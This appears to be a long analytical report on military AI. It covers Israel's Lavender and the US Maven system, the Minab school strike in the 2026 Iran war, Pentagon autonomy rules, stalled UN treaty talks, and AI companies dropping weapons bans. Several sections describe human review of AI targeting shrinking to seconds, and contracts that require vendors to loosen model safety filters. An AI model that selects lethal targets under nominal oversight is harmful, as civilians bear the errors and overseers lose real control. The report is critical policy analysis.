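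It is much less clear how many people died because of Lavender. The army did not attack everyone on the list. One of the six officers said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two of the war and stopped mainly to save bombs. That timing is hard to reconcile with the statement that officers got permission to rely on Lavender about two weeks into the war.

### The army's denial and later evidence

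The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account. In a reply to The Guardian, it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said it had no AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. A longer statement from the IDF (2024), updated in October 2026, says that neither tool can be the sole basis for identifying a target. According to the statement, an analyst must examine each suggestion independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and commanders must assess the expected civilian harm separately for every strike.

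The claim about prediction conflicts with a lecture that the head of Unit 8200's AI centre gave in 2023. He described a tool "for finding new terrorists" that ranked people by their resemblance to known militants, and stressed that people make the final decisions. Human Rights Watch believes that the tool was either Lavender or another one built on the same technology. If it was another one, the army's description of Lavender could be accurate but omit the most important fact, that a related tool ranked people in this way.

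The fullest later evidence comes from *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. It too describes Lavender as a database, which listed suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses. At least eight officers said that the amount of checking varied between units. Some units confirmed that a man was a militant only after overhearing him talk about his role in Hamas's armed wing, but three officers said that in other units a listing in Lavender was enough. The army replied that this was never its policy and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

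The army's written procedure and the accounts in +972 could both be true, since an army can have a strict rule that some units ignore. This seems to me the most likely reading of the evidence, though nobody outside the army knows how many units followed the rule.

The investigation also found that at 1 p.m. on 7 October the high command issued an order allowing mid-ranking officers to risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. In earlier conflicts with Hamas, officers had approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt, and the limit had rarely reached ten. A senior officer said the leadership believed Israel's existence was at stake, which fits Downes's argument that desperate states accept or seek more civilian deaths.

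Officers often estimated how many civilians were in a building by assuming that its residents had fled at the same rate as people in the surrounding blocks, a rate they judged from phone signals. These estimates could be hours old by the time of the strike. In November 2023 the air force tried to kill a money changer seven hours after anyone had last checked where he was. He had left, and the bomb killed two women.

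People wrote the order of 7 October, and AI software provided enough targets to use it on. The air force went through much of its carefully researched target bank within days, and intelligence officers could not have replaced those targets by hand nearly as fast. In November 2023 Israel halved the number of civilians that officers could endanger when attacking low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat, but more than a year later its rules were still far looser than before the war.

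### Maven in the war on Iran

The United States used the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir, in Iran. Maven is part of the military project that Google employees protested against in 2018. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) describes how Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals, classifies possible targets, recommends weapons for them and assembles the results into proposed strikes. Intelligence analysts, lawyers and commanders traditionally review the proposals before anyone fires.

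The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, written by an American air force officer. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said that AI had reduced work that used to take hours or days to seconds, and that people still made the final decisions on what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*.

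Maven included Anthropic's model Claude, even though Anthropic was in dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the model's use. Military Times reports that Claude ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. If so, it changed the work of both analysts and lawyers, because the lawyers only had to check a finished draft for problems instead of finding the reasons a strike was legal themselves. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the government told a court it had also used Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company. Nothing published so far shows whether either model was used for the target in Minab.

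### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The local prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 pupils, while Bloomberg put the number of children at 123, according to *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026).

The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the causes, quoting unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. By 2017 walls separated it from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings, but the American database still listed the site as military. An analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019, but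 recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Staff entered the old listing into Maven with other potential targets, and Maven returned the school as a recommended target for the first day.

The officials also blamed haste and too much trust in AI. The administration wanted an overwhelming first attack, and Central Command's staff used Maven to do much of the work on target lists in minutes rather than the hours it had taken in past conflicts. Some staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why.

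A separate group of specialists, who mapped where civilians were and suggested less dangerous ways to strike, might have caught the mistake. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut these teams by roughly 90 percent, and Central Command's had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from the teams reviewed the school. Such reviews had been routine in recent years but were not mandatory, and the officials could not say whether one would have caught the mistake.

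Palantir says that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Former military officials quoted by Military Times also blamed people for failing to update the data. This defence is partly reasonable, since the wrong entry would also have misled staff using paper maps. But after the strike Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, a safeguard the staff had apparently relied on before it existed. A person familiar with the work said the function had already caught some inconsistencies.

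These explanations are more compatible than the argument over blame suggests. The error began with an old record, and there is no evidence that AI chose the school on its own. Haste, misplaced trust in the software and the absence of specialists then removed chances to notice that the site had a playground.

United Nations investigators concluded in September 2026 that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime. They found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that this "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that their report is not binding.

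The Pentagon began its full investigation in March. Officials say it has been all but complete for months, but the department calls it ongoing. In October, Hegseth's advisers told staff that the report would stay unpublished until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. As of 26 November, the report was still unpublished and the government had not publicly accepted responsibility (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

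### Minutes per target

The time available to review a target is the total working time of the reviewers divided by the number of targets. Suppose an army has 20 reviewers who each work ten hours a day, or 12,000 minutes between them:

| Targets a day | Review time for each |
|---|---|
| 10 | 20 hours |
| 100 | 2 hours |
| 1,000 | 12 minutes |
| 10,000 | 72 seconds |

The staff numbers are invented, but increases of this size are real. According to The Organization for World Peace, Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli army, said that the army's targeting staff had at times produced 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the AI system produced 100 a day. That is 730 times as many. If the same staff had to check them all, a target that once got 40 hours of work would get a little over three minutes.

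Real armies can ease this problem by adding reviewers. They can also prepare targets before a war starts, as the Americans did in Iran, so 1,000 strikes in a day do not require 1,000 reviews that day. Software can save reviewers time by collecting the evidence in one place, and an army could use that time for more careful checks. The Pentagon had instead cut the staff who did some of those checks.

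A lack of time also doesn't fully explain the 20-second reviews in Gaza. The officer who described them did dozens a day, and even 60 would have taken only 20 minutes, although there was other work to do. If this account is right, the army had also decided that junior militants were not worth the trouble of a longer review. Another officer said that mistakes "were treated statistically".

A rule that a person must approve each strike allows all of this, because it does not specify what the person has to read, how long they must spend or what would be a reason to refuse. An officer satisfies the rule whether he investigates for a day or only listens for a man's voice. In both cases the army can truthfully say that a human made the decision, and a court or minister who reads the rule will find it unchanged.

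Experience with the software can weaken the check further. If nine suggestions in ten are right, an officer who questions them will usually find nothing wrong, and so learns to stop asking. The senior officer quoted by +972 said that staff at first checked that the machine had not made a mistake, but later checked only the target's sex. Officers could start questioning the suggestions again if they learned of the mistakes, but the Israeli army rarely tried to count the civilians its strikes had killed.

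A limit that required two independent sources for each target, or capped the number of strikes one officer could approve in a day, would be harder to weaken in practice. American doctrine is moving toward looser limits. Targeting guidance that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. A person monitoring such a system can stop a strike, but the strike does not need their approval. The same guidance warns against relying too heavily on AI, and the Pentagon says a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

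### Whether AI can spare civilians

Supporters of these systems reply that people also make terrible mistakes without AI. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. An American drone strike in Kabul in 2021 killed ten civilians after staff misidentified the target. Tired or vengeful people may also have worse judgment than a machine. The senior Israeli officer trusted a statistical system more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago".

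The Israeli army says its tools have "minimised collateral damage", in a statement quoted by the NZ Herald. It has published no figures that would let anyone check this, and the overall record in Gaza suggests the opposite. The monitoring group Airwars documented 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people, almost five times as many as in any comparable period it had recorded anywhere. But the army loosened its rules on civilian deaths at the same time, so these figures do not isolate the effect of AI.

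RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* accepts that machine learning could in theory help analysts make much more accurate decisions, but finds no sign that the army had a process for correcting the model during use. The Iran war has one clear example of AI saving lives, though the lives were those of American aircrews. The head of the air force's special operations command said AI had cut the time to get a threat warning to the cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

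The error at Minab is the most convincing argument for the technology. The school had its own website, and some targeting experts want software to compare each target with public sources such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. This check would be inexpensive and could have caught the error. Palantir's new function is a step toward this, although the evidence that it works comes from one unnamed person. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that armies seldom get such features because they rarely ask for them, which suggests that whether AI protects civilians depends mostly on whether commanders want it to.

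### Elected governments and military lawyers

Military lawyers did not prevent Israel from loosening its limits in Gaza. Israel and the United States are both electoral democracies whose armies employ lawyers to review strikes, and such countries are usually expected to keep their limits better than most. One Israeli officer told +972 that the army's international law department had never before given such sweeping approval for so many civilian deaths. The law leaves room for this because it does not precisely define an excessive toll or a feasible precaution. In the United States, a Republican congressman introduced a resolution to impeach Secretary Hegseth, accusing him of removing the most senior military lawyers and weakening civilian protection before the war.

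Democracy made more difference after the strikes. Israeli officers talked to reporters within months, and American officials described an unpublished investigation to the press, far sooner than the truth about Sverdlovsk came out. American legislators have also tried to force the release of the Minab report. In June 2026 senators moved to block Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon handed it over, according to the Associated Press' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). A House bill would require the report within 30 days of its completion, but that achieves little while the Pentagon says the report is incomplete.

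Competition in AI does little to explain why the two armies reduced their checks, since neither was responding to an enemy that used AI to choose targets faster. Israel's leaders were reacting to a massacre and feared a wider war. The American government faced no comparable threat and wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. Its campaign started fast, but by July Cooper was reportedly telling the White House that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, and in late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. Feldstein told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of their strikes with victory.

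## Rules on autonomous weapons in the United States and between states, 2012 to 2026

The Pentagon says that people made the final decision on every strike in Iran. No treaty required this, and American law doesn't require it either, even for a weapon that can choose its own targets. The main American limit on such weapons is Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy from 2012. Governments have been discussing an international rule for almost as long. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive, and in November a United Nations conference put off the international rule again.

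### What the directive requires

The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons with autonomous functions to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each target. A commander can exercise judgment in advance by deciding where to send a weapon, for how long and against what kind of target.

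Other provisions make the phrase somewhat clearer. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, and if it cannot, it must stop or request the operator's input. Trained operators must be able to check its status and switch its functions off. It must also pass a legal review and realistic tests against an enemy trying to defeat it. A drone that hunted tanks in a single valley for an hour could probably meet these requirements, but one that roamed with no limit on time or area would fail them.

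The directive treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets that an operator has selected, either individually or as a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks but not every tank of a given model. By this test, Ukraine's Bumblebee drone is semi-autonomous because it homes in on whatever its pilot has marked. Russia's V2U is autonomous if it searches for targets itself. A missile that locks on only after launch counts as semi-autonomous if its crew follows procedures that make it likely that the missile will find only the targets the crew chose, so the same missile could be classified either way depending on how people use it.

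Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the head of research for the first and the head of acquisition for the second.

| Weapon | Senior approval |
|---|---|
| Drone that homes in on a target its pilot marked | Not needed |
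| Supervised gun that shoots down missiles aimed at a crewed ship or base | Not needed |
| Supervised weapon that protects an uncrewed vehicle from other machines | Not needed |
| Jammer that disables equipment without lethal force | Not needed |
| Drone that searches an area for tanks and attacks them | Needed twice |
| Gun that picks out people as targets, even under supervision | Needed twice |

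When there is an urgent military need, any of these officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The military must still test the weapon and allow for human judgment. The directive excludes cyber weapons, mines, unarmed machines and anything that is not a weapon system, so it does not cover targeting software such as Maven.

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. A Pentagon official told Breaking Defense in 2023 that it prohibits no particular weapon, but according to Lawfare, people inside and outside the Pentagon have widely taken it for a ban. Lawfare also cites a Congressional Research Service finding that as of 2019 no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review, so it is hard to say how strict the review is. The review may have worked mainly by discouraging developers who expected to be refused. If so, correcting the belief that the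 directive is a ban could weaken the limit even if the text stays the same.

Human Rights Watch (2023) judged that the 2023 text showed the Pentagon was serious about having a process, but called it an inadequate response to the ethical and legal problems of these weapons.

### Hegseth's January memorandum

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War (2026). Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, but AI researchers use the word for how well a system's behaviour matches what people intended. On that reading, he was accepting some risk that military AI would do things its users did not want.

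The directive also allows some of that risk. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still achieving the mission. Hegseth added guidance on which to favour when safety and speed conflict. Seven weeks before the attack on Iran, he told officials to approach such trade-offs "as if we were at war".

He also created a monthly Barrier Removal Board under the head of research, with authority to waive any requirement not in a statute. The memorandum lists testing, certification and contracting among the obstacles to remove. It does not mention Directive 3000.09, but the directive is not a statute. On a plain reading, the board could therefore waive the senior review without the urgent need or the deputy secretary's signature that the directive requires for a waiver. The head of research, who has a vote in that review, would then oversee waivers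 of it. There is no public evidence that the board has waived the review.

Hegseth also ordered that every contract for AI services include "any lawful use" terms within 180 days, by 8 July. The department was to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The order was general, although its best-known use has been against Anthropic. He also wanted the newest models in service within 30 days of public release, which leaves little time to find out how a new model fails in military work.

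A later memorandum from Hegseth extended the same preference for speed to legal review. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, he told commanders in September to count delay as a risk when deciding on weapons against drones, and he set a ten-day target for legal reviews of those weapons. This is easier to defend than haste in general, since the targets are machines and slow approval can leave soldiers exposed.

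### The April doctrine and the June order

The Pentagon has not published the targeting doctrine it revised in April, but NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* quotes from it. The doctrine states that the speed of future war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". This forecast is in a chapter about the future, and the doctrine says that in current practice a person initiates each action. It also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but does not provide any.

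In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued by the White House on 5 June, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. Annual reviews make sense for a technology that changes this fast, but they also give officials who find the rule inconvenient regular chances to loosen it.

The order also tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or block an AI system the armed forces depend on. This would take away the leverage a company has when it runs its model in the cloud. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" against the order's policies. An agency head can grant exceptions of up to a year and must report each one to the White House.

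Trump's order forbids agencies from using AI to conduct unlawful surveillance or censor free speech, and holds commanders and agency heads responsible for protecting civil liberties. But under its closing clause, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) calls the order's assurances "lip service".

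The order also cancelled President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and its guidance, which listed uses of AI that agencies must avoid, such as taking people out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Cancelling the list does not mean the government wants to do those things, and Trump ordered a new policy on governing national security AI within 90 days. Part of the new guidance will be in a classified annex, so the public cannot compare that part with the old list.

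### Whether the directive has changed

The deadline for the revised directive passed on 3 September. No new text seems to have been public by early December, so the 2023 version is the latest public one. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished the revision without publishing it. The defence act for 2024 requires it to tell the defence committees in Congress about any change within 30 days, so some legislators should know whether the directive has changed.

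The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) warned clients that a revision could radically change the American approach. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours a more modest update and shares Horowitz's complaint about vague terms. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* recommends that the definition cover software that selects targets and directs other weapons, because that is where the decision to strike is increasingly made. Although CSIS supports faster adoption of autonomy, this change would extend the requirement for senior approval to more systems. A version of Maven that could order strikes without a person, for example, would need the same approval as a drone that hunts for tanks.

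The wording will matter less if nobody carries it out. The directive requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI. Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that 29 of the plan's 64 tasks were incomplete in April 2026 and that the office in charge had filled three of its ten posts by February, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

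The GAO also asked officials on ten AI projects, including tools that identify targets, how they were following the plan's principles. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the principles. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use. The ten were a small sample of more than 300 projects, some were at an early stage, and most had taken at least first steps. The January memorandum can't explain all of this, because the council had stopped meeting more than a year earlier. Officials blamed other priorities, including guidance on generative AI.

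### A command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered work on drones under a single headquarters led by a four-star officer. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and wants the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027.

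The president can probably create the command under existing law, but the commander needs Senate confirmation. The special powers over budgets and purchases that Hegseth wants may require legislation, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would set up a similar command with its own budget line and authority to run operational tests. Support for it looked uncertain in early December, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. The officials in charge of the project wrote that if Congress does not act, the secretary can delegate the powers he already has.

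The command would create a large organisation to get autonomous weapons into use, without changing the rules on human judgment. Under the Senate bill it would also test the weapons, so it might have to delay its own programmes when a test went badly. CSIS reports a request of roughly $54 billion for 2027 for the Pentagon's existing autonomous warfare group, which began with $225 million. The request is about 3.6 percent of the $1.5 trillion that Trump has requested for defence, compared with the roughly 1 percent that Scharre gave for AI. The comparison is rough because much of the money would buy drones, and Congress may not approve the request.

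### Declarations and summits

The United States has also promoted its approach abroad, launching the Political Declaration in 2023. States that endorse it promise to keep military AI within international law, test it, retain the ability to switch it off, and have senior officials oversee its most consequential uses. Much of this resembles Directive 3000.09. Neither China nor Russia has endorsed the declaration, and it provides no way to check whether the states that have are keeping their promises.

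A separate series of summits on responsible military AI has produced a non-binding text each time. Reuters reported these results:

| Summit | Countries that supported the text | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60, including the United States and China | Israel declined; the hosts did not invite Russia |
| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60, including the United States | China declined |
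| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of 85, including Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine | The United States and China declined |

At the last of these, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries did. That may explain some of the refusals to sign. But the text was voluntary and mostly affirmed human responsibility, so signing it would have restricted an army very little, and Ukraine signed even though it has more reason than most to fear falling behind an enemy. Some delegates instead attributed the refusals to tension between the United States and its European allies.

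### The Geneva talks

The main negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new rule. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Guardian, notes that the parties have not agreed on a new law regulating weapons in 30 years.

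In October 2026, 163 states supported a General Assembly committee's call to negotiate an agreement on autonomous weapons. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, then asked the convention's review conference in November to start negotiating a binding treaty and finish within a year. The prospects were poor. In September, Le Poidevin (2026) had reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that the United States and Russia were resisting international rules.

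The conference ended on 21 November after an all-night session. Its parties agreed to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument over the next two years. The experts who draft it can recommend making it binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), but governments don't have to accept that recommendation. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the agreement a "significant achievement", which was reasonable given that more than ten years of discussion had not produced even a mandate to draft an instrument. However, a campaigner quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) called the result "pushing the can down the road", and the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

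Accounts differ on who was responsible for the final collapse. The Guardian blamed Russian objections, while Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, lists the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of the proposal. Under a consensus rule one firm objection is enough, so Russia may have spared the other two from having to block it. Two of the three are electoral democracies. All three had recently used AI in war, or were still doing so, and stood to lose more from a binding rule than most of the countries that asked for one.

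Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could write one without the states that oppose it, as governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. Such a treaty would bind only the states that joined. Five European democracies have recently left the landmine treaty because they fear an attack by Russia, which never joined it. Still, any government can block a text under the consensus rule of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and a treaty among willing states could at least define what human control means.

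The Red Cross has proposed banning autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people, and restricting the rest. Under this rule, an army could keep its missile defences but not an autonomous drone that targets infantry.

### Washington and Beijing on human control

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, and their governments described the result differently. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", without explaining what those were. The Chinese government said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went furthest, saying the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such commitment in either side's written statements.

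If Bessent was right, the American government accepted a limit in November that, in its April doctrine, it had expected it might have to abandon. But the promise would be easy to keep, because a commander who launches a drone and lets it choose whom to attack is "involved", and so is an officer who spends 20 seconds on each name. The 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons is narrower and more useful, because it concerns one decision. Neither agreement provides for verification.

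### Whether existing law is enough

The Pentagon answers its critics that the law of armed conflict applies to AI as it does to any other weapon, as Horowitz stressed, and that commanders remain responsible for what they use. Trump's order adds that the armed forces answer to elected leaders through the chain of command. On this argument, a company that could switch off a weapon in the middle of a battle would interfere with democratic control, though voters did not choose the company and it may know little about the battle.

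Critics reply that the law covers much less than this suggests. It requires feasible precautions but does not specify whether a person must choose the target, how thoroughly an army must test a weapon or who must approve it. In the United States, the senior review is required only by policy. If suppliers must accept any lawful use, and a board can waive any rule that is not in a statute, the only remaining limits are statutes and treaties, hardly any of which deal with autonomous weapons.

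Command responsibility also works mostly after the event, and only if someone is willing to enforce it. A commander who launches a well-tested drone that then mistakes a bus for an army truck may have committed no crime. Even when investigators suspect a crime, the government can delay releasing the facts, as it has with the Minab strike.

The critics have the better argument here. The senior review is meant to stop a bad weapon before it kills anyone, and the law has no equivalent step beyond the legal review, though the Pentagon is right that the law would still bind its forces if it scrapped the directive. The argument about democracy also supports a role for Congress rather than leaving the decision to the Pentagon alone. Congress could write the senior review into a statute so that the Barrier Removal Board could not override it, but so far legislators have mainly asked for reports.

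### How much the American texts prove about rivals

All three American documents refer to rivals, but their public wording gives no evidence for the claims. Hegseth's memorandum mentions adversaries and an "AI arms race" without naming a country or a weapon. The quoted parts of the April doctrine mention adversaries' advances only in general terms. Trump's order asserts that competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties", but it gives no example. Both the January memorandum and the June order have classified annexes, which might contain intelligence on rivals.

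China's disregard for civil liberties in Xinjiang is well documented, but little is known about how its army uses AI. Russia's V2U is the best example of a rival fielding an autonomous weapon, but even the experts who stress it are inconsistent about how much autonomy Russia has fielded. A CSIS paper says that nobody has yet fielded true autonomy from start to finish, with Russia closest, and later says that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". A government could make a reasonable case for looser rules by pointing to Russia, but that case does not appear in these texts.

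The timing also does not suggest that rivals were the main cause. Russia and China were already rivals in January 2023, when the Biden administration renewed the directive and kept its senior reviews. The V2U appeared in between, but a new American government that regarded such rules as bureaucracy also took office. In his memorandum, Hegseth describes the United States as ahead in military AI and tells it to build on that lead.

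## Google's pledge not to build AI for weapons, 2018 to 2026

In June 2018 Google promised not to build AI for weapons, one of the best-known company pledges on military AI. It withdrew the promise in February 2025, and in April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Like other company pledges, it lasted only as long as managers wanted to keep it or feared opposition from their staff.

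### The revolt over Maven

Google had been helping the Pentagon's Project Maven analyse drone footage with AI. In April 2018 thousands of employees signed a petition asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work, and dozens resigned in May, according to Kelleher's *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* reports that Google confirmed it would not renew the contract and published its AI principles a few days later.

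In these principles, Google listed "AI applications we will not pursue". It ruled out weapons and any technology "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". It also ruled out "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms" and technology whose purpose conflicted with international law and human rights. Under the remaining item, Google would pursue AI that posed a material risk of harm only if it thought the benefits substantially outweighed the risk. Google said it would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, recruitment, veterans' health care and search and rescue.

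Peter Asaro, a media scholar who had co-written an academics' letter against Google's military work, called the weapons promise "really strong". But according to Stanford CIS's *Google just released a set of ethical principles*, he asked of the surveillance clause, "Who and what dictates the norm?" The weapons clause was also open to argument, because a general-purpose model does not have injury as its principal purpose, even if an officer uses it to choose targets. It is debatable whether the clause would have ruled out Maven itself, since the software only labelled what was in the video.

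In October 2018 Google dropped out of the competition for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles, though it also lacked some of the required certifications. But in 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government and military. Google said the contract did not cover weapons or intelligence work.

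In May 2024 about 200 people at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, signed a letter saying that military contracts conflicted with the company's AI principles. البوابة التقنية's *موظفو DeepMind يحتجون على عقود جوجل مع جهات عسكرية* (2024) reports that the signatories were about 5 percent of the laboratory and had received no meaningful answer by August. Google also fired 28 employees that year who had protested against Nimbus, according to The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026).

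### OpenAI and Meta loosen their rules

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The new policy still did not allow customers to harm people or "develop or use weapons", but it no longer mentioned the military. OpenAI said that some national security work fitted its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was developing with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

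Meta's Llama models are open-weight, and their terms of use prohibited military use and espionage. On 4 November 2024 Meta announced an exception for American defence and security agencies and their contractors, arguing that democracies would benefit if American open models did better than Chinese ones. Three days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to China's army had adapted an older Llama model for military intelligence. Meta said this broke its terms, but it had no way to stop the researchers, so the ban had restricted them less than the American agencies that complied with it.

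Companies did not yet have much military business to compete for. Fortune (2024) reported later that month that most of the American military's work with generative AI appeared to be small projects and tests.

### What Google changed in February 2025

Google removed its list on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement, Google's *Responsible AI*.

| | June 2018 | February 2025 |
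|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Google will not design or deploy AI for them | No mention |
| Surveillance | None that violates international norms | No mention |
| International law and human rights | No technology whose purpose conflicts with them | Work will "stay consistent with" widely accepted principles |
| Weighing benefits against risks | Where there is a material risk of harm | For all work |

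In 2018 Google pledged not to build AI for weapons, whatever the benefits. Since 2025 it can approve such work if it judges the benefits large enough, and outsiders would find it very hard to show that it had broken its commitments.

Google's reasons were that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that governments and standards bodies had published common frameworks for managing its risks, and that democracies should lead in "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". The spread of general-purpose AI might justify rewriting the weapons clause, but it does not explain why Google deleted it. Common standards for managing risk do not settle whether a company should make weapons. The case for deleting the clause therefore depends mainly on the argument about competition and democracy.

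### The Pentagon agreements

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO (2025), announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The Intercept sued to obtain the paperwork, and *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the companies had agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, an AI portal for all its personnel, with Google's Gemini. More than 1.3 million people used it in its first five months, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon reaches agreements with 7 leading AI companies* (2026).

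Google extended its contract to classified work on 27 April 2026. A Pentagon official confirmed the agreement to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026), but neither side has published the text. The known terms come from a single source who spoke to The Information, a technology news site. Reuters could not verify them, as Newsmax's *Google Signs Classified AI Deal With Pentagon* (2026) notes. They are:

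- The Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose".
- Both parties agree that the system is not meant for mass surveillance inside the United States or for autonomous weapons, and "should not be used for" either, unless there is "appropriate human oversight and control".
- Google has no right to "control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making".
- Google must help to adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

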